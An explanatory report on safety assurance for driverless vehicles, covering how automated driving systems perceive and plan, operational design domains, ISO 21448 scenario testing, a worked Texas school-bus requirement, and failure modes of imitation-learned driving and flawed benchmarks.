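# Trusting AI to drive: context-sensitivity, uncertainty and safety assurance for autonomous vehicles

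## How driverless vehicles work and who answers for their safety

A driverless or autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that travels without a human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) consists of the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, with no person supervising moment by moment. Research prototypes date back to the 1980s. By late 2026, companies in the United States and China were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in such cars. Judging whether those rides are safe takes some knowledge of how the software interprets a street scene and decides when to brake, and of who has to act or take responsibility when it gets the scene wrong.

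### From the street to the brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, along a street where a delivery van has stopped at the kerb. A child steps out from behind the van, 22 metres ahead of the car.

First, the car's sensors detect the child. Robotaxis typically carry cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Recognition software turns their data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction software then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. It might give a 70% chance that the child keeps walking, a 20% chance that the child stops and a 10% chance that the child runs back. Planning software compares possible paths for the car and selects the one that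 scores best on safety, traffic law and progress. Control software converts that path into brake pressure and steering angle. The whole process repeats many times a second.

Suppose the loop takes 0.3 seconds to respond, during which the car travels about 4 metres. On a dry road, where the car can slow by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 14 metres to stop and ends up 4 metres short of the child. On a wet road, where it can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 24 metres to stop, so it hits the child at roughly 25 km/h.

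In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton, writing as Bosch's director of vehicle systems safety, traces errors from the sensors to the vehicle's actions. Sensors have physical limits, so their data is noisy and incomplete. The software that interprets the data is also imprecise, which adds more uncertainty. The vehicle must then choose an action based on that interpretation, sometimes when no option is clearly the safest. The action's effect depends on the road surface, the weather and the speed. Other people also react when the vehicle brakes, which changes the scene the sensors capture next.

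Developers build most of the recognition stage by training neural networks on large sets of examples rather than writing rules by hand. Training adjusts the networks' internal numbers until the outputs match the right answers. Prediction is largely learned in the same way. Planning often mixes learned components with written rules, and control mostly rests on conventional engineering. The automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800 counts anything that produces inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge" as an AI model, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) report in *What's Really Different with AI?*. For example, a network learns a statistical version of what a child looks like from behind a van, and the quality of that version depends on the training examples.

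### Modules, single networks and models that take instructions

The pipeline above is a modular design, in which separate components pass defined outputs to each other. An engineer can inspect these outputs afterwards to diagnose a failure. If the car failed to brake, the engineer can check whether the child was missing from the object list (a recognition error) or present with the wrong forecast (a prediction error). The drawback is that the list leaves out anything its format doesn't cover. If it has no field for "chasing a ball", the planning software never receives that fact, however clearly the cameras captured it.

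An end-to-end design replaces most of the chain with one network, which developers train to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. The network can use anything in the image that helps predict good driving, including things no engineer thought to name, but there may be no list of objects to inspect. According to Nolte and colleagues, large learned models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, which no person can follow, and a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Many developers combine elements of both designs, for instance by training one network to output recognised objects as an intermediate step, or by adding a separate rule-based check on the final path.

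Vision-language-action (VLA) models are a newer type of driving system. They map camera images and text to driving actions, and can also explain in writing what the car is doing. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) use the example of SimLingo, a camera-based research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. Passengers can instruct it in ordinary words, which makes it flexible but also creates a new way to cause a crash. If a passenger tells the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, the system has to refuse. Conventional designs avoid this problem because they accept little from the passenger beyond a destination. Yu and colleagues also note that the explanations make passengers feel safer, but a fluent explanation of a manoeuvre is weak evidence that the manoeuvre was sound.

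### Who has to be ready to act

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how duties are divided between the human and the car. Up to Level 2, a human drives. The car may steer and brake on its own, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and react to the child if the car does not. At Level 3, the ADS drives under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, may look away but has to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Level 5 would be Level 4 without limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

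A car's automation level specifies only who must supervise or do the driving, whether a person or the system. People often read the levels as grades of driving quality, but a Level 4 car can drive badly.

Today's driverless taxis are Level 4, which means they are designed to drive only within an operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of conditions the developer designed the ADS to handle: places, road types, speeds, weather, light and traffic. An ODD might consist of one city's surface streets at speeds up to 70 km/h, in any weather short of heavy snow. An ODD can grow or shrink. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, after some of them had repeatedly driven into construction zones. According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides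 on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every market that had them but continued its service on city streets.

The fallback is the required response when the ADS fails, leaves its ODD or cannot continue with enough confidence. At Level 3, it starts with a request to the person in the driver's seat. At Level 4, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state, without such help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere may send the vehicle information or advice but does not steer or brake.

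The passenger, then, has no more responsibility for the driving than a passenger on a train. The company that builds or runs the vehicle must show that it is safe, and a public authority decides whether to accept the evidence. Under the first global UN rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, manufacturers have to demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. California's freeway order likewise stands until Waymo has demonstrated to the DMV that its corrective actions work.

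### When every part works and the car is still wrong

Carmakers have long experience in making such demonstrations for a different kind of danger, the failure of parts. In conventional safety engineering, they list the components, work out how each could fail and how much harm would follow, and then add protection, such as a second brake circuit or a sensor that cross-checks another. This method works well for faulty parts, and a driverless car still needs it.

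If the planning software in the wet-street example assumed dry-road grip, kept the car at 50 km/h past the van and left too little room to stop, the child would be hurt even though no part was broken. The cameras and computer would have worked, and the brakes would have delivered exactly the pressure the software requested. The car would have lacked what Burton calls functional sufficiency, the ability to interpret its surroundings correctly and make safe decisions in all the circumstances it may meet. This is much harder to achieve than having parts that work. The industry has since created a separate standard for the problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

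Burton gives a real example from Volvo, which began testing automated driving in Australia in 2017. Its system could recognise deer and elk and predict their paths, but it could not do the same for kangaroos, whose movements did not fit what it had learned. Kangaroos account for 90% of collisions between vehicles and animals in Australia. The problem arose because the designers in Sweden had not anticipated kangaroos, not because a component had failed.

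Nolte and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to the open world, in which developers cannot foresee every situation, rather than to machine learning. A car built entirely from hand-written rules would have met the same kangaroos, and its programmers could have forgotten them just as easily. Machine learning adds further problems. It can be hard to tell whether the training data covers the conditions of use, why the model gave a particular output, or whether a trivial change in the image would have altered it. The distinction matters to anyone assessing a vehicle, because replacing the neural network would solve only these additional problems.

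These examples involve two kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. The kangaroo example involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the system has not learned. More or better data can reduce it. Volvo could collect footage of kangaroos, train on it and test again. Until then, it could keep the cars away from roads where kangaroos are common.

The van at the kerb is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the situation itself. Training on a million more parked vans might give a better estimate of how often a child steps out from behind one, but it would not reveal whether a child is about to step out from behind this one. The remedy is to drive slowly enough to stop if one does. At 30 km/h the car in the example stops within about 11 metres even on the wet road, half the distance to the child. Slowing down can therefore keep the car safe even when its prediction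 of what is behind the van is very uncertain. Many real scenes involve both kinds of uncertainty, and an assessor has to ask about each, since a developer who answers every doubt by promising to collect more data has dealt with only one.

Some risk remains after all of these measures, and engineers call it residual risk. Nolte and colleagues say developers can reduce it but never remove it, because nobody can remove the uncertainty of the open world. Vehicle standards therefore require only the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that the residual risk is below what society accepts. Where to set that level is partly a moral and political question that testing cannot settle.

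Companies usually defend the safety of their vehicles with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until a test result or an analysis can support each of them. For example, the broad claim might be that a car is acceptably safe in a particular city. A narrower claim would be that it is acceptably safe near parked vehicles, and a still narrower one that it passes them slowly enough to stop if someone steps out, whether the road is wet or dry. Braking tests would support that last claim. A critic who points out that the tests used new tyres has found a defeater, the field's term for a specific reason to doubt a claim. The company then has to test worn tyres or admit that its evidence doesn't cover them.

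The safety case that Yu and colleagues built for SimLingo shows how much such a case depends on its stated setting. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. It supports this with claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, which it works through for nine ordinary situations such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. Accepting safe instructions matters because a car that refused every instruction could not complete a trip. But the case specifies that the system runs in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor and simulated pedestrians who behave at random. Even a flawless argument in that setting would give a regulator no reason to allow SimLingo on public streets.

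Burton adds that if no convincing safety argument covers the whole ODD, the developer has to narrow the ODD until one does. With its freeway order, California's regulator in effect applied this rule to a company that had not applied it soon enough.

### Where driverless vehicles run in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. In mid-November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and its freeway service, now on hold, had covered five of them (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Earlier in the year Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, a figure UA.News repeated on 2 December in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company also said its cars had driven over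 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026.

Most of those figures come from the company itself. The California figures come from filings with the state's Public Utilities Commission, which *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed. According to the filings, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. Empty cars also put pedestrians and other drivers at risk, so any account of public risk should include those miles.

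The Chinese technology company Baidu runs the other very large service, Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) reported a footprint of 30 cities in October 2026 and a total of more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by the end of that month. The distance includes driving with a safety operator on board. In August, Baidu counted over 240 million fully driverless kilometres out of 350 million, a little over two thirds. The list of cities includes places where the public cannot yet ride. In London, for example, Baidu began tests in July with safety operators in the cars and planned to take its first passengers in 2027. Baidu also reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 250,000 a week. Apollo Go now covers much less distance than Waymo. Its vehicles drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) worldwide in the third quarter, compared with Waymo's 33.3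 million miles in California alone.

Together, the two companies therefore operate cars with nobody on board responsible for driving in more than 15 but fewer than 45 cities. The Chinese developers Pony.ai and WeRide also had driverless taxi services running by the end of 2025, and UA.News lists Tesla, Zoox and Motional among the companies expanding in American cities. Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Stumpf.

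## Stating what the vehicle must understand about its surroundings

Context-sensitivity is the ability to respond to what an object or event means in its situation, not only to what it looks like. No test measures this ability directly. An assessor can only check whether a car does a particular thing in a particular situation, so someone must first turn the general ability into a list of situations and required responses. A good list separates three abilities that people often group together as "understanding".

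### Limits, meanings and hidden risks

A car needs to notice when conditions are outside its ODD. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a car whose ODD sets a maximum rain intensity. The car uses the rain sensor that controls its windscreen wipers, and treats the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the ODD's maximum.

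Hawkins and colleagues want developers to examine what happens when a car approaches the limit of its operational design domain (ODD) from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case, the car may detect the limit too early or too late, misjudge it, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. If rainfall fluctuates around the limit, a car could begin and abandon a pull-over every few seconds. One remedy is to have the car treat itself as outside the ODD for a minimum period.

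A car can also be well inside its ODD, label every object correctly and still misread the scene. A parked school bus with its lamps off is an obstacle to drive around, but flashing red lamps mean that children may be about to cross. Similarly, traffic cones that fell off a lorry are debris, while cones placed in a slanting line close a lane. Tests of whether a car can make these distinctions therefore work best in pairs that show the same object in two settings. For example, a car that stops for every school bus would pass a test with the lamps flashing, and only a second test with the lamps off would reveal the error.

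Adjusting caution to risks not yet visible is a different task again, because the sensors have detected nothing to respond to. Outside a school at eight in the morning, a careful driver slows down even when the pavement looks empty. Nolte and colleagues analyse a case much like the child behind the van, with a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles. They trace the danger to a specification that never mentioned occluded areas, which the sensors can't see into. Once the specification covers these areas, the developer can require the car to allow for hidden pedestrians and require training data with the areas labelled. An assessor should measure the car's speed past the gap even when nobody steps out, because if only collisions are measured, every run without a pedestrian looks like a success, however fast the car was going.

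### From the ODD to test cases

The work starts with a sufficiently detailed description of the ODD. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "people" is too coarse an entry for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But adding detail quickly multiplies the number of combinations. Ten features with five possible values each already give nearly ten million.

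A scenario describes how a scene develops over time. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes MUSICC, a British prototype of a scenario catalogue for official approval tests. It stores scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car meets a stopped school bus coming the other way". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a speed of 20 to 60 km/h and a first sighting at 30 to 150 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and software can generate thousands of these from one logical scenario.

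Catalogues easily end up limited to what their compilers happened to think of. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a more systematic method, which crosses 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in the ODD. Each pairing produces a family of scenarios with its own pass/fail criteria. An empty cell in the grid reveals an overlooked combination, but the method does not detect behaviours or conditions that were left out of the grid.

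For each scenario, the developer must then specify what the car should do. Hawkins and colleagues identify the points where the car makes a decision and compare the real situation with what the car believes. At a roundabout, a car that misses a cyclist may pull out and hit them, while a car that wrongly believes a cyclist is there may stop for no reason and be struck from behind. Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by the real situation and the car's decision. They leave out the belief because a false belief is only one possible cause, and the car might detect the cyclist and pull out anyway. The resulting requirement might be "When a cyclist is approaching on the roundabout, the car shall wait", which testers can check without examining the software.

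Myers and Saigol call requirements that allow no exceptions prescriptive. If the car causes a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably, the whole system fails. They use risk-based rules for matters such as safety margins, where a good driver sometimes accepts a smaller gap to avoid braking harshly. Under these rules, a single run receives only a severity level, and whether the system passes depends on how often each level occurs over many runs.

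The remaining step is to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness in the system into hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) separates weaknesses into insufficient performance and insufficient specification. A camera that can't pick out a bus's red lamps against a low sun has insufficient performance, but a better camera won't help if nobody specified what the lamps mean. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) sets out a process in which developers identify triggering conditions from the ODD and build test scenarios around them. In practice the order is less strict, because a failed test often exposes a condition nobody had listed.

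### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car stops for a loading bus in daylight, as tests confirm | Area 2: engineers know that low sun can hide the bus's lamps from the camera |
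| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has tested a bus covered in snow, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has tested a bus reflected in a shop window, and the car would misjudge it |

Developers aim to shrink Areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows the usual method. Software generates layouts in a simulator, and a layout that makes the navigation software break a safety limit counts as a discovery from Area 3. Once engineers record the scenario, it belongs to Area 2. If they fix the problem and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, it moves to Area 1. They can also restrict the ODD so that the car no longer encounters the scenario.

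Area 3 can become very small this way, but nobody can show that it is empty. Once a tester can name a scenario, it is no longer unknown, so no list of scenarios can describe what is left. Testers also cannot try every scenario because, as Hawkins and colleagues note, an urban street has too many to specify exhaustively. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, add that the remaining triggers tend to be hard to anticipate. Engineers can guess that poor light will impair a camera, but they are much less likely to foresee a problem caused by a combination of weather, traffic and the car's internal state.

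Random testing can put an upper limit on the rate of hazardous acts. Suppose a car handles 10,000 randomly chosen school-bus encounters without a hazardous act. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a fleet that meets a million loading buses a year, up to about 300 hazardous acts a year would be consistent with the test results. Ten times as many tests without a hazardous act would lower that limit to about 30, but no finite number of tests would lower it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the test encounters resemble those on the road, which may stop being true when a school district buys a new type of bus.

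The standard therefore requires an argument about residual risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer sets acceptance criteria, shows that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets them, and checks after release whether that estimate was accurate. Burton and McDermid object that the standard offers no guidance on setting numerical criteria. They also think it neglects resilience, by which they mean a system's ability to absorb unforeseen events. The second objection seems to me more serious, because a developer can still pick a number but can't write a specific fix for a scenario nobody has imagined.

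### The Texas school-bus law as a worked requirement

Traffic law is a good source of requirements because it already links situations to duties. Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, an engaged ADS is legally the operator of the vehicle, and a driverless car may use the roads only if it can obey traffic law. Section 545.066 requires a driver approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped for students and is operating its visual signal. The driver may go again when the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal stops. An assessor could turn this rule into the following requirements.

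| Situation | What the car shall do | What the tests vary |
|---|---|---|
| Bus loading, red lamps flashing, car approaching from either direction | Stop before reaching the bus | Direction, lane, speed, light |
| Only a left-turn lane separates the car from the bus | Stop | Lane markings, number of lanes |
| A barrier, or a strip closed to vehicles, separates the two roadways | Continue with care; the law does not require a stop | Type of divider, gaps in it |
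| Stop arm hidden or missing, lamps flashing | Stop | Position of the obstruction, type of bus |
| Bus stopped, lamps out of view | Approach slowly enough to stop if the lamps prove to be flashing | Distance at which the lamps appear |
| Other cars passing the bus | Stop, and stay stopped | Number and direction of the cars |
| Car already waiting for the bus | Wait for one of the three legal releases and a clear path | Order of events, children near the road |

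A hidden stop arm is an easier problem than it seems, because Texas school buses must have warning lamps, while stop arms are optional. Section 547.701, which FindLaw reproduces, is the source of the "visual signal". It requires four alternately flashing red lamps, two at the front and two at the rear, visible from 500 feet (152 metres) in normal sunlight. A recognition system should therefore detect the lamps rather than wait to see an arm.

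Hidden lamps are harder, because the duty depends on what the bus is doing, and the section makes no exception for a driver with a blocked view. Suppose a lorry hides the lamps until the car is 20 metres from the bus on a wet road. With the response time of 0.3 seconds and the wet-road braking from the earlier example, the car can stop in time from about 41 km/h. But the lamps flash, so a single camera image may show one of them dark. If the software needs another second of video to be sure, the highest safe speed drops to about 30 km/h. The time the software needs to recognise the lamps therefore limits the car's safe speed, and the assessor can test that limit.

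The exact wording of the law matters on divided roads. The Texas transport department's advice to drivers, *School bus safety*, says they need not stop when the bus is on the opposite roadway of a divided highway. An engineer working from that sentence might count a left-turn lane as a divider, which the statute expressly rules out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Austin road where a Waymo car passed a loading bus in January 2026 had a left-turn lane but no divider, and that human drivers were passing the bus too.

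Those human drivers are a particular problem for learned systems. In most traffic, a stream of cars moving past an obstacle is decent evidence that passing is safe, and a network trained on human driving may well learn this. But here, other cars passing the bus doesn't make it legal to pass. A useful test is to send five cars past the bus while the ADS waits, then check that it is still waiting.

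The rules for moving again also need interpretation. Any one of the three releases legally permits the car to move, but none requires it to. If the car can't read a bus driver's wave reliably, it can wait for the bus to move or the lamps to stop. It should also wait if the lamps have stopped but a child is still in the road. The car must not treat the lamps as stopped just because a lorry blocks its view of them, so the requirement should specify a clear view of the unlit lamps for a few seconds.

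Even this one section of law requires a large test programme. Two directions, four road layouts, three views of the lamps, two views of the stop arm, three traffic patterns and four light or weather conditions make 576 combinations, and varying speed and distance would add more.

### Rules, formal models and general understanding

The school-bus table is an example of enumeration, in which people write down rules and scenarios one by one. Its great strength is that an outsider can check it, because each requirement traces back to a line of law and another laboratory can repeat the tests. Its weakness is that people's intentions for a system are richer than anything they manage to specify, which Burton and McDermid call the semantic gap. For example, the table does not require the car to stop if a bus's lamps have failed and children are climbing out, though any sensible driver would stop.

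A formal model replaces many separate rules with a few general ones and explicit assumptions about other people. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. As Myers and Saigol summarise it, RSS defines reasonable behaviour mathematically, so that one can prove no collision should occur if all road users keep to it. For a car following another, the minimum safe gap is

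$$d = v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v_r + at)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $t$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $b_r$ is the least it will then brake, and $b_f$ is the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 14 metres a second. The rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 or more. If the front car brakes at no more than 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 19 metres. If the developer assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6, the gap falls to about 15 metres. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but a real car may brake harder than the developer assumed. IEEE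 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users such models must consider. It leaves the numerical values open, so an assessor still has to ask why the developer chose 6 or 8.

Formal models handle distance and speed well but capture little of what things on the road mean. The formula above, for example, has no term for a flashing lamp. Myers and Saigol also observe that human drivers guard against other people's unreasonable behaviour, for instance by not stopping just beyond a blind bend, even though drivers behind have a duty not to hit them. Near a school, a model needs to treat a child running into the road as foreseeable, and somebody has to make that judgement before the model can calculate anything.

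The case for relying on a learned model's general understanding starts from these gaps. A model trained on enormous amounts of driving data, images and text may have learned that a child often follows a ball, or that people stepping off a bus whose lights have failed still need room. Nobody has to anticipate each case, and in an open world that is a serious advantage over the other two approaches.

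It is hard to know how far the vehicle's understanding extends. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how sensor noise affected a vision-language-action driving model in six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four. Average error was also a poor measure of danger, because two kinds of disturbance could produce the same average while one caused far more of the severe errors. An assessor therefore can't infer safety in one setting from good performance in another, and still needs the scenario list. Burton and McDermid left end-to-end learning out of their 2023 proposals because they thought it raised too many open questions.

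Researchers disagree about how much of this trouble is due to machine learning. Nolte and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional sequence in which engineers specify a system, build it and test it against the specification. In Koopman's view, rigorous engineering gives good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, and learning from data weakens that reason. Nolte and colleagues' open-world argument is also relevant here. In their parked-vehicle case, they identify the hazard, the safety goal and the missing specification without deciding whether the car uses a neural network, and only the requirement for labelled training data is specific to AI.

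The school-bus law supports them on the requirements, which are the same for any design, and Koopman on the evidence. In a hand-written system, an assessor can find the line of code that decides whether a left-turn lane divides a road, and correct it if it is wrong. A learned system may have no such line, so the assessor has to infer the rule from how the car behaves on many roads.

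## Finding failures of learned driving in experiments

Most learned driving systems are first trained by imitation learning. Developers record people driving, then train a network to choose the path, or the steering and braking, that the person chose at each moment. Experimenters have found several ways this fails, and a test that exposes one can miss the others.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a network copies a careful driver almost perfectly but occasionally steers a little too far to the right. The recordings it learned from rarely show the car half a metre too close to the kerb, because a careful driver seldom gets that close. The network has therefore learned little about what to do there, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. That takes the car even further from the situations in its training data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

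A short calculation shows how bad it can get. Let $e$ be the chance that the network picks the wrong action at any one step, measured in situations from the human's drives, and count one unit of cost for every wrong step. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, a drive of $T$ steps would cost $eT$ on average. In the worst case the network never finds its way back after its first mistake, and every later step is wrong as well. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and makes $T-t+1$ steps wrong, so the average cost is

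$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \le e\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1) = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \le eT^2$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this argument informally. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point to problems where the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

A network that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 would make an average of 0.06 wrong decisions over one minute ($T = 600$) if mistakes had no consequences, and about 18 if it never recovered from a mistake. Over two minutes, the figures are 0.12 and about 69. Real driving usually falls in between, since a car that drifts slightly can often drift back.

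Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network drives, an expert marks the right action for each situation it gets into, and the developers add those examples to the training data and retrain it. The total penalty for mistakes then grows roughly as $ueT$, where $e$ is the error rate in situations the network itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert needs two seconds, or 20 decisions, to return the car to the middle of the lane, the same error rate leads to about 1.2 wrong decisions in one minute and 2.4 in two. But if the mistake is a collision, no expert can undo it, and the guarantee is no better than before.

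One experiment tested DAgger on a racing game in which a simple program steered a kart using the game's images. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

Later theory is less reassuring than the 2010 argument, which counts each action as right or wrong. Steering is a matter of degree, and a network is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some such systems a simple imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, and that this can happen even when the system naturally damps out disturbances. They also found ways to avoid the problem, such as planning several actions at a time or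 training on an expert whose driving varies enough.

Corrective training is now a regular part of research on end-to-end driving. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that SimLingo, the CARLA research system, comes much closer to collisions when it drives itself than the driving in its training data did. To correct this, the researchers ran an expert program alongside SimLingo in simulation and trained it on the program's corrections. Because the expert is a program, people don't have to label every situation by hand. Such labelling limits how far the original method can scale, according to *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026).

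An assessor can test for compounding error by starting the car slightly off course, for instance half a metre from the lane centre and pointing at the kerb, and checking whether it returns to the centre. Long drives can also reveal this error, provided the model controls the car throughout.

### Learning the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when a network learns a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. At ten decisions a second, the recording contains 300 decisions, and the driver stays stopped in all but the last. A network that learns "if the car is stationary, stay stationary" is right 299 times out of 300 without using the light as a cue. When it drives, it stops at the first red light and stays there after the light turns green.

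More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the cue is just as reliable in all of them. Testers must separate the cue from the cause. For example, they can hold the car still and switch the light to green, then repeat the run with the light red, as in testing a school bus with its lamps on and off.

There is good evidence that such cues can be enough for a high score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. A small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no camera images, matched the best systems of the time. It had learned that cars mostly continue their current motion.

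The navigation system supplies another shortcut. Many models receive a target point on the route ahead and learn to steer towards it instead of inferring where the lane goes. People can also deliberately mislead a network by tampering with road signs.

### Scoring a plan or letting the model drive

The speed-only network did well because nuScenes is usually used as an open-loop test. The model receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, and software measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The next scene comes from the recording regardless of the model's output. In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls the car, so the next scene depends on where the car ends up.

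Distance from the human driver's path is a weak measure of danger. If the human stopped half a metre short of a pedestrian, a path that ends one metre further on hits the pedestrian but has only a small error. The error can also be large when the model's path is safe, for example when the model would have safely overtaken a cyclist but the human waited behind. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop tests also keep the model in situations a human created, usually leave out other drivers' reactions, and skip the controller that turns a path into steering.

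Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between open-loop error and closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few systems. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, had the lowest error (0.73 metres) but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, with an error of 0.92 metres.

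Longer training can even move the two measures in opposite directions. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes experiments on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in scenes that software had rebuilt from real drives. Training longer on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error among comparable versions but added the most scenes with an at-fault failure. The final version, which had practised on its own driving, still had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of these, and in 31 the car was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. A car can follow the right path through a left turn and still hit oncoming traffic because it arrives too early.

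Defenders of open-loop testing can reasonably argue that better scoring closes much of the gap with closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks whether a four-second plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores, though NAVSIM put 3 of the 28 pairs of systems in the wrong order. They also cite Waymo research in which models with lower open-loop error had fewer closed-loop failures, as long as the models shared one architecture. Open-loop tests may therefore be much more useful to a developer comparing versions of its own system than to a regulator comparing different companies' systems.

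One exception is SafeDrive, which had the best collision record of the eight in NAVSIM but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the protocol behind these scores measures slow driving separately.

Closed-loop tests can also mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, which runs in CARLA. They found that its controller often discarded the model's steering and aimed the car at the navigation target instead, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. They reran UniAD and another well-known model, VAD, on a ten-route subset without this override, then also corrected the spacing of the target points to match the models' training data. For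 comparison, they ran a "driver" that ignored all sensors and followed the route at a constant 5 metres a second.

| Driver | Score with default controller | Score when the model steers | Score with target points corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |

Under the default settings, two respected models scored less than five points above a driver that could not see. Wang and colleagues put the normal variation between repeated CARLA runs at about five points, so the difference could be chance. UniAD's 34-point fall is far too large to be explained by that variation, although ten routes are a small sample. VAD drove better than UniAD after the corrections, but UniAD ranked first among five models in *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop test built from real traffic scenes, so a ranking from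 one benchmark is poor evidence about the models themselves.

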